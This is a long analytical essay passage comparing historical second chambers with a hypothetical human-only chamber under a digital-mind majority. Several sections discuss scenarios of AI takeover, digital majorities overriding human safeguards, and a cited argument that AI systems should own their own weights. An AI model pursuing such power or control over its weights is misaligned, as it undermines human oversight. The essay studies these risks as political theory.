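| Case | Who chose the members | Could the government win by adding members? | What a change to the chamber's powers or seats required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1911 | Inheritance and ministers | Yes, without limit | An ordinary Act | Lost its veto |
| New Zealand, 1950 | Ministers | Yes | An ordinary Act, after 1947 | Abolished |
| South Africa, 1955 | Provincial politicians and ministers | Yes, after an ordinary Act | An ordinary Act, for the Senate's size | Lost its independence |
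| Zimbabwe, 1987 | White voters and their representatives | No | Unanimity until 1987, then 70 per cent | Lost its reserved seats |
| Canada | Ministers | Only up to eight | Consent of most or all provinces | Kept its veto |
| Australia | Voters | No | A referendum | Kept its veto |

The chambers that kept their power differ from those that lost it more in legal protection than in legitimacy. An appointed chamber is easy to attack because nobody elected it, and easy to pack because ministers choose its members. The British and New Zealand chambers had both weaknesses, so those cases cannot show which one led to their loss of power. Canada is the most useful comparison with Britain because the law there limits packing. Its senators have no more claim to speak for voters than life peers do, and Mueller and colleagues rate their chamber lower than the Lords. Yet the Senate has kept a veto that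 the Lords lost. A Canadian government cannot add unlimited members or change the chamber's powers by itself, whereas a British government could do both.

Legitimacy seems to affect how far members use the powers they have. Members who expect the public to question their right to interfere will interfere less. Canada's appointed senators generally let government bills through in the end, while Australia's elected senators brought down a government. The Lords has kept roughly the same legal powers since 1949, but peers defeated governments more often after most of the hereditary members had left.

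The protection in Canada and Australia may itself depend on federalism. Their provinces and states have their own governments and a reason to defend the second chamber. The majority in the lower house cannot change the rules without the agreement of people it does not control. South Africa and Zimbabwe also had entrenched rules, but theirs left the decision to members of parliament. Strijdom could add more members, and Mugabe needed to persuade only a few.

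Luck also played a part. The House of Lords in 1909 and the Australian Senate in 1975 both refused to let a government have its money, and an election followed each time. The Liberals and their allies survived in 1910 and the Lords lost its veto, whereas Whitlam lost heavily and nobody in office wanted to punish the Senate. If the Unionists had won in January 1910, the peers could have said that the voters agreed with them, and their veto might have lasted years longer.

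Six cases are far too few to separate the effects of elections, federalism, entrenchment and legitimacy. Russell (2012) counted 78 national parliaments with two chambers in October 2011. The cases here are famous because something dramatic happened in most of them, which makes loss of power look more common than it is. Baturo and Elgie (2018) give a similar warning about their study of second chambers in dictatorships. They list the circumstances in which rulers changed these chambers, but cannot rule out that the same circumstances existed where nothing changed.

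The six cases are not independent of one another either, because all of them come from Britain or its former empire. *The Strange Revival of Bicameralism* cites the common view that the British parliament was the main model for almost every two-chamber legislature, though it treats that view partly as a myth. Politicians in these countries did know the British precedents, and New Zealand's Liberals asked for extra appointments in 1891 partly because a British prime minister had done so in 1832. The later cases may show that a method of defeating second chambers spread from one country to another, rather than that unelected chambers lose their powers wherever people get the vote.

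## Why a chamber reserved for humans might be proposed

The number of people who could vote for MPs grew more than tenfold between 1831 and 1910. If digital minds had the vote, their numbers could grow tenfold in a year or two, because anyone with enough computers could copy them. Humans would then be a minority of the electorate, and some of them might ask for a second chamber that only humans could join.

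Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, explain why digital minds, whether AI systems or copies of human brains, could multiply quickly. Humans take nine months to be born and many years to grow up, but a copied mind would be an adult at once. It would probably also cost less to support than a person, who needs food and housing. Population changes that take humans several centuries could therefore happen within part of one lifetime. Growth would slow only when hardware, energy or money ran short.

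### How quickly humans could become a minority

Suppose a country has 50 million human voters and one million digital voters, each with one vote. The number of human voters stays the same, while the number of digital voters doubles every six months. These figures are hypothetical and only illustrate the arithmetic.

| Time | Digital voters | Share of the electorate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 million | 2% |
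| 1 year | 4 million | 7% |
| 2 years | 16 million | 24% |
| 3 years | 64 million | 56% |
| 4 years | 256 million | 84% |
| 5 years | 1,024 million | 95% |

The digital voters overtake the humans late in the third year. A British parliament can last five years, so digital minds could cast 2 per cent of the votes at one election and 95 per cent at the next.

In general, if *H* humans and *D* digital minds can vote, and the number of digital voters doubles every *d* months, humans lose their majority after *d* × log₂(*H* ÷ *D*) months. Here that is 6 × log₂(50), or about 34 months. Starting with 100,000 digital voters instead of a million would add only twenty months, but doubling every two years instead of every six months would let humans keep their majority for about eleven years. The speed of copying therefore matters more than the initial number of digital voters.

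Digital minds might disagree among themselves, so a digital majority would not always outvote the humans. But copies of one mind would probably vote alike, at least until their experiences diverged, and a group that votes alike can decide an election long before it is a majority. In this example, digital minds make up less than a quarter of the electorate after two years. If they all backed one side, that side would need only about 34 per cent of the human vote to win.

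### Shulman and Bostrom on voting

Shulman and Bostrom, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote mainly about sharing resources, but they saw that the same problem affects voting. If digital minds were an enormous majority, democratic principles would entitle them to political control, including over welfare payments and property law.

An online *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* presents humans with a choice between giving up or modifying democracy and accepting that they will become a tiny minority of voters. The paper itself leaves more room for compromise. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what people would do if humans could make exact duplicates of themselves. They expect that countries would change their constitutions to stop elections going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". One possible change would make people share their voting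 power with their copies. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if such a rule would be fair to humans who could copy themselves, a similar rule may be fair to digital minds.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) write in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, "we must either modify one-person ...". They also suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally copied minds, to reduce the incentive for such copying. They offer all these propositions tentatively.

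Regulating the creation of digital minds would let every digital citizen keep a full vote, but it would be hard to enforce because a person could secretly copy a mind on a private computer. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would have to monitor privately owned computers that could run such minds.

### Other ways to count copied voters

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar point about the rule "one AI instance, one vote", which would give most power to the digital beings that copied themselves fastest. But it also suggests that digital beings with real moral standing should have political representation. A workable rule would have to give them a say without rewarding copying.

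People who have debated the problem online have suggested several rules:

- **A shared vote.** A mind and its copies divide one vote between them. In the illustration, digital minds would hold 2 per cent of the voting power however many copies they made.
- **A waiting period.** New copies wait before they can vote, as children do. An eighteen-year wait would put off the digital majority by eighteen years.
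- **A penalty for illegal copying.** Anyone who makes an unlicensed copy loses their own rights to it.
- **A composite representative.** Citizens contribute memories to an artificial leader, whose designers merge any duplicates, so copying yourself gains you no influence.

None of these is a complete answer. Under a shared vote, two copies that had lived separate lives for decades would each still count as half a voter. Sharing votes also does nothing about minds that a company builds from scratch. A waiting period only postpones the problem. Critics of strict licensing replied that copying would be so profitable that people would do it anyway, creating a large illegal population with no vote.

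### What a human-only chamber would be

All these rules except the composite representative limit either the number of digital citizens or the weight of their votes. A human-only chamber would limit neither. Digital minds and humans would have equal votes for the main elected chamber, but only humans could choose the members of the second or sit in it. The idea is a thought experiment for comparison with the House of Lords and does not come from Shulman and Bostrom or the other writers discussed here.

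The chamber could have any of three powers, each of which the Lords has held in some form.

| Power | What the chamber could do | Parallel in the Lords | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Block any bill | Most bills before 1911 | Humans could block laws that affect only digital minds |
| Delay | Hold up a bill for a limited time | Most bills since 1911 | The digital majority would grow during the delay |
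| Veto on listed subjects | Block bills on, for example, human voting rights, property or welfare | Bills to postpone an election | Someone has to decide which bills are on the list |

A delay would give humans time to persuade the other chamber, but would not protect them if they failed. In the illustration, the number of digital voters would quadruple during a one-year delay. The delay could also feel much longer to digital minds, since Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that they could run at least thousands of times faster than human brains. A year would feel like a thousand years to a mind running a thousand times faster.

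A veto on listed subjects would protect humans where they had most to lose and leave other matters to the majority. But people would argue about which bills the list covered, and someone would need the final say, as the Speaker of the Commons has over what counts as a money bill. If an officer of the digital majority decided, the veto might protect very little, but a human-only chamber that decided for itself could turn a short list into a general veto.

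### Protection for a permanent minority

In an ordinary democracy, a party that loses an election can hope to win the next one. Once digital minds outnumbered humans, humans could win only with digital allies, and the human share of the vote would keep falling for as long as copying continued.

Digital minds could harm humans without disliking them. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a basic income, a regular payment from the state to every citizen. If a fast-growing digital population had the same right to it, the government could afford only a small payment for each citizen, which might be enough for a digital mind but too little to keep a human alive.

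*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, an online critique, answers that fairness does not require equal payments. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that others do not receive, and few people call this unfair discrimination. This is persuasive, but it shows only that a digital majority could fairly pay humans more, while a human-only chamber would let humans insist on the higher payments.

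Protecting humans might take very little from the majority. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving them all to digital minds, and giving digital minds 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. They think an economy run by digital minds could be so rich that humans might find their 0.01 per cent at least 90 per cent as good as having everything. The critique objects that they do not explain the 90 per cent figure. Presumably they mean that extra wealth matters less to people who already have plenty. If they are even roughly right, a human veto that only protected a minimum share of resources would take almost nothing from anyone else.

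They also compare special protection for humans with the protection societies give to minorities with expensive needs, citing elderly people, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. These examples support spending money on a minority more clearly than giving it a veto. The monarch, for example, has kept a throne and a public income but no longer refuses assent to bills.

### Privilege by birth

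The main objection to a human-only chamber is that people would qualify for it by being born into the right group, as they did for the hereditary House of Lords.

Shulman and Bostrom state two principles that make this objection more precise. Under the principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in the material their minds run on, such as brain tissue or silicon. The principle of ontogeny non-discrimination applies the same rule to beings that differ only in how they came into existence.

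Suppose a woman has her brain copied into a computer, and the copy thinks and feels exactly as she does. The human-only chamber would admit the woman but not her copy, although by both principles they matter equally. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans in such cases would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, calls it "noxious bigotry" to deny an AI full moral consideration merely because it does not belong to our species.

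Defenders of the chamber could reply that every human would have a vote for it, whereas hereditary peers were a few hundred people with power over everyone else. But a large group can also hold an unfair privilege. White Zimbabweans elected the members for their reserved seats after decades of white minority rule. Humans would also be a formerly dominant group trying to keep some power after losing an election.

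A better reply is that equal moral status does not always require equal treatment. Bostrom and Shulman say this themselves, and mention the ease of copying digital minds as a reason for different rules. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that an AI system could in principle be a person even without consciousness, if it had a sense of justice and could form its own idea of a good life. But they also think identical treatment would be hard to justify, because humans and artificial persons would differ in what makes them the same individual over time, what they need to go on existing, and why they cooperate.

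If the reason for the chamber is that AI systems can be copied, membership should depend on whether a mind can be copied. Schwitzgebel points out that some AI systems might be impossible to duplicate because they rely on fragile or uncontrollable processes. Such a system could not flood an election with copies of itself, but a human-only chamber would still exclude it. A chamber open to any mind that cannot be copied, or that has given up copying, would fit the argument better.

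Defenders could instead argue from human needs. Humans have bodies that need food and shelter, and they cannot move to cheaper hardware, so they have interests that digital minds do not share and might overlook. This is a stronger reason to reserve the chamber for humans, but it supports a veto only on bills that affect those needs.

Some defenders would deny that digital minds have any interests. According to the online critique, the principle of substrate non-discrimination permits this, because it applies only to beings with the same conscious experience. Someone who believes that only biological brains can be conscious could accept the principle and still give digital minds no rights. But that belief is an argument against letting digital minds vote at all, and it cannot easily justify letting them vote for one chamber but not the other.

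### Would exclusion wrong digital minds?

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that denying the vote to some digital minds could wrong them. They imagine Emma, a digital mind modelled on scans of thousands of human brains, with mental abilities at least equal to an adult's. The company that made her rents out her labour. She cannot vote, own property or make contracts as she chooses, and the company bars her from developing or expressing political views. Bradley and Saad call this wrongful disenfranchisement, because a rational agent like Emma has a significant interest in having a say in the rules she lives under.

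They consider whether the company could solve the problem by appointing an officer to defend Emma's interests. They think this might be necessary but would fall far short, because Emma is also subject to laws and institutions that the company does not control. They also don't think that doubt about her consciousness excuses the company. In their view, the company needed to justify its treatment of her even if there was only a 1 per cent chance that her interests mattered as much as a human's.

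Bradley and Saad do not discuss a human-only chamber. Emma would be better off under one than she is in their story, because she would have an equal vote for the other chamber. The value of that vote would depend on the human chamber's powers. If it could veto every bill, Emma and a billion others like her could not outlaw their own mistreatment without human consent. She would have a real say over most of the laws that governed her if it could veto only bills on a short list of human interests, so the moral case for the chamber is strongest when its powers are narrow.

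Uncertainty about whether AI systems are persons also gives some support to a narrow chamber. Schwitzgebel expects AI systems whose personhood is debatable, meaning that reasonable people could think they deserve full human rights or fall far short of deserving them. A society that gave such systems full rights might sacrifice human interests to machines that have no comparable interests, but one that refused might commit terrible wrongs against persons. Giving digital minds the vote while keeping a limited human veto would reduce both risks without removing either.

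If a company could manufacture voters who shared its opinions, it could win control of the elected chamber, and a human-only chamber would not prevent this. The human-only chamber could block some of the resulting laws, but the elected chamber would still represent only the company. Rules on who may create voters would therefore also be necessary.

### The law in 2026

No country lets an AI system vote. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that today's AI agents lack the capacities a person needs, and that future systems will probably gain them only if developers deliberately build them in.

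Some American states have already passed laws against giving AI legal personhood, the status that allows an entity to hold its own rights and duties. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024. In Ohio, House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025, would also declare all AI systems nonsentient and prevent them from owning property or managing companies. The bill lapses at the end of 2026 unless the legislature passes it first. Declaring AI nonsentient by law answers a question about consciousness that scientists have not settled, and the declaration would apply even to a future system with strong evidence of suffering.

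One reason to refuse AI systems legal personhood is that it could obscure human responsibility. For example, a company might blame its software for harm its managers should have prevented.

Legal personhood would not automatically bring the vote, since companies are legal persons in Britain and cannot vote for MPs. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) calls the question of which rights AI persons should have perhaps the most profound one still open. Many human rights protect biological needs that AI systems may not share. But Bradley and Saad's argument for the vote applies to any rational agent, biological or not, who has to live under the law.

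Public opinion may be the larger obstacle to giving digital minds the vote. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, the median forecast was that ten years after the first digital mind was created, 60 per cent of citizens would believe that digital minds existed. The experts expected half of citizens to support basic protection from harm, but only 30 per cent to support further civil rights, which need not include voting. About fifty experts answered each question, and their estimates varied widely. If the estimates are roughly right, human voters would be slow to enfranchise digital minds. While humans were still the majority, they could also demand a chamber of their own in return for doing so.

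## Would a human-only chamber lose its powers in the same way?

A human-only chamber with the legal position of the House of Lords in 1909 would probably lose its powers faster than the Lords did. Ministers could add members to it, an ordinary Act could limit its powers, and the number of digital voters could grow far faster than the British electorate ever did. A better design could block most of the methods that British governments used, but only while someone enforced the rules protecting the chamber.

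Nobody has set up a human-only chamber, and the writers on digital minds do not discuss how one would fare. The comparison is therefore inferred from British history, except for points credited to a named writer. The figures again assume 50 million human voters and an initial one million digital voters, whose number doubles every six months.

### The British devices against a human-only chamber

| Device | What it depended on in Britain | What could block it |
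|---|---|---|
| An election on the issue | Both sides treated the voters as the final judge | A separate vote of humans on any change to the chamber |
| Adding members | Ministers controlled admission, and no law limited numbers | A fixed number of seats, filled by human voters, and a protected definition of "human" |
| A law to bypass the chamber | The peers' consent, which the threat of new peers secured | A requirement for the chamber's consent, and an income for humans that ministers cannot withdraw |
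| Using the bypass to weaken the chamber further | A bypass that covered changes to itself | A ban on such changes without the chamber's consent |
| Self-restraint | Members who accepted that others had a better claim to decide | No complete legal remedy |
| Removing members | The chamber's consent, which ministers won by letting some members stay | Consent from human voters as well as from members |

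The easiest way for digital minds to limit the chamber would be to win an election. Suppose everyone votes and every human opposes the limit. After three years, when digital minds cast 56 per cent of the votes, the limit would still pass if about 89 per cent of them supported it. The share of digital minds needed would fall to 60 per cent after four years and just over 52 per cent after five. If digital minds are a share *s* of the voters, they can outvote all humans when more than 1 ÷ (2*s*) of them agree. Asquith had to fight two close elections, but a digital government could improve its chances by waiting.

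The peers had no good answer to the elections of 1910, because the third Marquess of Salisbury's doctrine had made voters the final judge. Members of a human-only chamber could argue that the electorate as a whole has no right to remove a protection meant for part of it. That argument would have legal force only if the constitution required a separate majority of human voters to remove it.

Ministers could not pack a chamber if humans elected its members to a fixed number of seats, but they could try to change who counted as human. A digital copy of a woman's brain would share her memories and might sincerely call itself human. If the law accepted this claim, anyone with enough computers could create far more "human" voters than the 400 or so peers Asquith might have needed. The definition of a human would need as much protection as the number of seats, even though it would be the hardest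 rule to defend morally.

Asquith could get the peers to accept a bypass of their veto because he could add enough members to outvote them. A digital government that could not add members would need some other threat, most likely a financial one. If many humans lived on payments from the state, ministers could offer to continue the payments if the chamber gave up its veto. Humans with enough property or a constitutional right to an income would be harder to threaten.

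A chamber that had accepted a bypass could protect its remaining powers with a clause like the one Lord Wakeham's commission proposed for the Lords. This clause would also prevent a two-step repeal. Humans would do best to insist on such a clause from the start, since the British government declined to add one later.

No law can make members use their powers, and under the Salisbury convention peers chose not to use all of theirs. Members whom millions of humans had elected would have more confidence than the peers did, but some might agree with Bradley and Saad that denying a rational agent a say in the laws it lives under can wrong it. They might then hesitate to veto a bill that hundreds of millions of digital voters supported. Most of Zimbabwe's white members had stopped defending their reserved seats before losing them.

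A digital government could copy the deals of 1999 and 2026 by letting sitting human members stay for life while digital members filled the vacancies. Members might accept because the loss would fall on later generations of humans. Human voters would have less to gain from such a deal, so their consent should be required too. But a very rich government could offer every voter a fortune to agree.

### Why its powers might erode

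Opponents of a human-only chamber could attack it more harshly than Liberals attacked the Lords, because a commoner could hope to receive a title but a digital mind could never qualify as human. The chamber would also lose its claim to speak for the country much faster. The peers had about eighty years to get used to a wider electorate, whereas in the illustration humans fall to 5 per cent of voters in five years.

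Sooner or later the chamber would probably block something the majority valued. Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure could lead to the frequent deletion of "obsolete" digital minds, because a new mind can replace an old one at once. Digital voters might want a law against this, and human members might reject it to save electricity for human use. The majority would then have much stronger grounds for anger than in 1909, when the peers rejected a budget partly to protect landowners from a tax, because the human members would be letting voters die.

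Conflicts over resources could be just as serious. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that sustains one human for a month might sustain ten digital minds for a year. At that rate, each human would use as much energy as 120 digital minds.

If digital minds were deleted often, a founding agreement would also weaken. Many of those that had accepted the chamber in return for the vote might be gone within a few years, and their replacements would never have agreed to it. Such promises can lapse even among people, who live much longer, as Labour's 1999 promise to the remaining hereditary peers did.

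### Why its powers might last

Human voters would elect this chamber's members and would have a lasting reason to protect it, because its veto would protect every human's basic needs. By contrast, few people had anything personal to lose when the Lords lost its veto. Voters could defend the chamber much as Canada's provinces defend their place in the constitution.

Humans could also demand the chamber in return for giving digital minds the vote. If digital voters later abolished it, they would be breaking the agreement that gave them power.

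*Against Coercion* (2026) argues for an agreement between humans and AI but does not propose a human-only chamber. It argues that an AI system should own the computing resources it needs and its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it behaves. A system whose existence was secure would gain little from a violent takeover, which would be risky and use a lot of energy. The paper argues that such a system would stay loyal, rather than quietly prepare to seize everything, partly because AI systems would need the agreement to protect them from one another.

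This gives digital minds a reason to keep a legal order, but they could protect one another just as well after abolishing the human veto. The argument is stronger if digital minds vary widely, and Shulman and Bostrom expect some to differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. A group that feared becoming a minority might defend the human veto as a precedent for its own protection. If most digital voters were copies of a few minds, not many would have that motive.

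Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe a future in which humans and digital minds both do well than to stop one group from trampling the other later. To make the arrangement last, they suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that live well, want to preserve it, and design their successors to want the same. This would be like protecting the House of Lords by making sure that nearly every new voter supported it.

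Many people would object to parents engineering a child's loyalties before birth. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, so there may be no neutral starting point. They also think a digital mind might hold engineered preferences without the inner conflict that an engineered child could suffer. In their later paper, however, Bostrom and Shulman warn that an AI's consent does not reliably protect its interests, especially when someone has engineered it. Engineered support could make the chamber stable, but it would be weak evidence of its legitimacy.

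Copying could also undo the plan. Suppose that 99 per cent of digital minds want to preserve the chamber and double in number every six months. If the other 1 per cent double every five months, they will make up half the digital population in about sixteen and a half years. If they double every three months, that will take just over three years. The plan would fail unless society controlled who created digital minds and how quickly.

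### What the peers could fall back on

Peers who lost their powers kept their property and the protection of the courts. Those who left the House in 1999 could vote for MPs and stand for the Commons. The ministers who defeated them were also human and relied on the same police, courts and property law, so losing a vote in Parliament did not threaten a peer's life or livelihood.

Humans might lack this security under a digital government. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar explain why using the philosopher John Rawls's conditions that give people a reason to cooperate fairly: no one is strong enough to dominate everyone else, everyone is vulnerable to attack, and resources are limited but not desperately scarce. An artificial person could split into many copies, live indefinitely and run on electricity instead of food, so it might not need human cooperation at all.

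Howells-Whitaker and Lazar leave open whether these conditions would hold. Their definition of an artificial person includes a sense of justice, so such a person could treat humans fairly without needing anything from them. But humans would then depend on the majority's fairness alone, while the peers could also rely on its self-interest.

This difference would change the choice between yielding and resisting that the peers faced in 1911. By the same reasoning, members should resist only if *p*, the chance that the threat is real, is less than 1 − *D* ÷ *V*, where *V* is the value of the veto and *D* the value of what they keep by yielding. A peer for whom *V* was twice *D* should have resisted only if *p* was below 50 per cent. If humans believed that only the veto protected them from ruin, *V* might be a hundred times *D*, and they would have reason to resist even if *p* was 98 per cent.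 A human-only chamber might therefore be less willing than the Lords to give way peacefully.

International law could give humans some protection outside the chamber. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that humans would keep the right to government protection from harm by AI under any scheme of AI rights worth considering. Every member of the United Nations has ratified at least one of the nine core human rights treaties, and about 80 per cent have ratified four or more. But a government has to carry out its treaty duties, and a digital majority would choose that government. The treaties would help most if other countries still had human majorities and were strong enough to insist on compliance.

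*How to Count AIs* (2026) considers a future in which AI systems run corporations that own much of the economy, and points out that humans could still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Under a digital majority, humans would still have votes but could no longer count on winning elections or controlling regulation. The human-only chamber would then have to provide most of the protection that democracy gives humans when AI systems run the corporations.

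### Delay against a growing majority

The Lords could use delay because the electorate changed little while a bill waited. A human-only chamber that held up a bill for a year would face four times as many digital voters when the bill came back. If digital minds were 56 per cent of the electorate at the start, the share of them needed to win a vote that every human opposed would fall from 89 to 60 per cent.

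Delay could still expose a mistake or give humans time to persuade digital voters. But if those voters stayed unconvinced, the delay would leave humans in a worse position to bargain. Humans would do better to settle permanent protections while they still had most of the votes than to rely on delaying bills later.

Human members might also be unable to keep up with their work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the century from 1925 to 2025 with the same technological change but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would make worse decisions because they would have less time to understand each development. Fixed schedules would add to the problem. American regulators held a key meeting on a COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because they had to give at least 15 days' public notice.

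A digital government could take advantage of this by sending the chamber thousands of long bills in a week. If bills could become law without the chamber's consent after a time limit, as British money bills can, humans could lose their veto by falling behind with their reading. If silence counted as refusal, the veto would survive, but the government could fairly complain that the chamber was blocking bills it had not considered.

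Members would probably turn to AI advisers. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI systems cannot yet hold office, but human politicians all but promise to do whatever their AI advisers recommend. The economy improves, and people in many regions benefit. If a human-only chamber were made up of such politicians, its veto would be only as independent as their advisers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that "guardian AIs" could protect people from very persuasive systems, though people would then have to find guardians they could trust.

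Faster change would also require stronger protection. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property kept happening at their usual intervals, but in digital time, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. Suppose one such upheaval happens on average every hundred years. If society moved ten times faster, someone with fifty years left to live could expect five. If the upheavals struck at random, the chance of escaping them all would be less than 1 per cent. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that humans would need "ultra-stable" peace and protection for their social and economic position.

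### Who would enforce the entrenched rules

Entrenchment protects a chamber only if those with power obey the constitution. A digital majority that controlled the courts, the police and army, or the economy might not need to amend the constitution to override the chamber.

Judges would have to interpret the founding agreement, as they interpreted the 1911 Act in the Jackson case. Judges chosen by the majority could decide that a copied brain was human, or that a bill on electricity did not affect human needs. To prevent this, the human-only chamber could choose half the judges in such cases, and a tie would leave its veto in place.

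Control of the police and army would be harder to share. The officers at the Curragh made the British government back down in 1914 by threatening to leave the army. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that even dictators have needed supporters who could desert them, but that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies could end this dependence. A minority could not count on a machine to refuse an order. Bostrom and Shulman argue that several groups in society should jointly supervise and control any autonomous AI security force.

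They also describe a form of entrenchment that the Lords never had. Humans and digital minds could create "treaty bots", AI systems committed to enforcing a constitution or the rights of a minority, and exact copies could preserve the commitment. But humans might be unable to trust a bot that both sides built together, because the more capable side could hide a flaw that the other would miss. Humans could instead design the bot and let digital minds inspect it, but only if humans could make one that was good enough. They would have a better chance of doing this early, before the gap in ability grew.

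Acting early also risks making mistakes permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that such agreements could be set up to continue even after both sides regretted them, and Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many specific permanent choices early. To let people correct mistakes, the agreement could allow changes with the consent of both chambers and of human voters, but this would give the majority a reason to pressure those voters.

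The majority could also use its economic power without breaking any rule. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects that if human work earned a much smaller share of income, most income would go to the owners of capital and land. Humans without either would depend on the government. Even humans who owned businesses could lose influence if the digital economy grew faster. The paper gives the example of the United States, whose economy would have been about the size of Germany's in 2020 if it had grown half as fast since 1950.

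The Commons had strong leverage over the King in 1910 because no ministry could govern unless the Commons granted it money. A human-only chamber would need something comparable to withhold, but humans might have nothing the majority needed.

*From Slaves to Synths* (2026) asks whether human law would remain sovereign over AI systems that surpassed people in almost every field. If the majority controlled the courts, the security forces and the economy, the chamber would last only as long as the majority chose to respect it. If it controlled only one of them, entrenchment could still make an attack on the chamber slow and difficult.

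### Would a narrow veto provoke less resistance?

The history of the Lords gives some support to a narrow veto. The peers have kept their veto over bills to postpone an election since 1911, and voters had little reason to resent it. However, the peers agreed to the wartime extension of 1940, so the veto's survival does not show that it would withstand a serious dispute. A rarely used power can still provoke a government when it blocks something important, as happened with the tax credits votes of 2015.

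A human veto limited to vital interests, such as food, shelter, safety and a minimum income, would block fewer bills than a general one. It might also cost the majority less over time. If a guaranteed income for humans took 1 per cent of the economy's output, and output doubled every year, the same income would take about 0.001 per cent after ten years, and the majority would gain almost nothing by abolishing it.

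Land is different because the supply on Earth is fixed. If humans could stop digital minds from replacing farmland with solar panels and data centres, the restriction would burden digital minds more as their population grew, so even a narrow veto could cause a serious conflict. It would also leave humans exposed to harmful laws on subjects nobody had thought to include.

The chamber would probably lose its veto soon after digital minds became the majority if ordinary laws could change its powers and the government could add members or redefine who counted as human. If any such change instead required the separate consent of human voters, but the majority controlled enforcement, the veto would probably last until it blocked something the majority badly wanted.

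The chamber would be most likely to keep its powers if human consent were legally necessary, both groups shared control of the courts and security forces, humans had a secure income, and the veto covered only vital interests. Even then, enough digital minds would have to want the agreement to last, because a hostile majority that kept growing could eventually overcome any of these protections.
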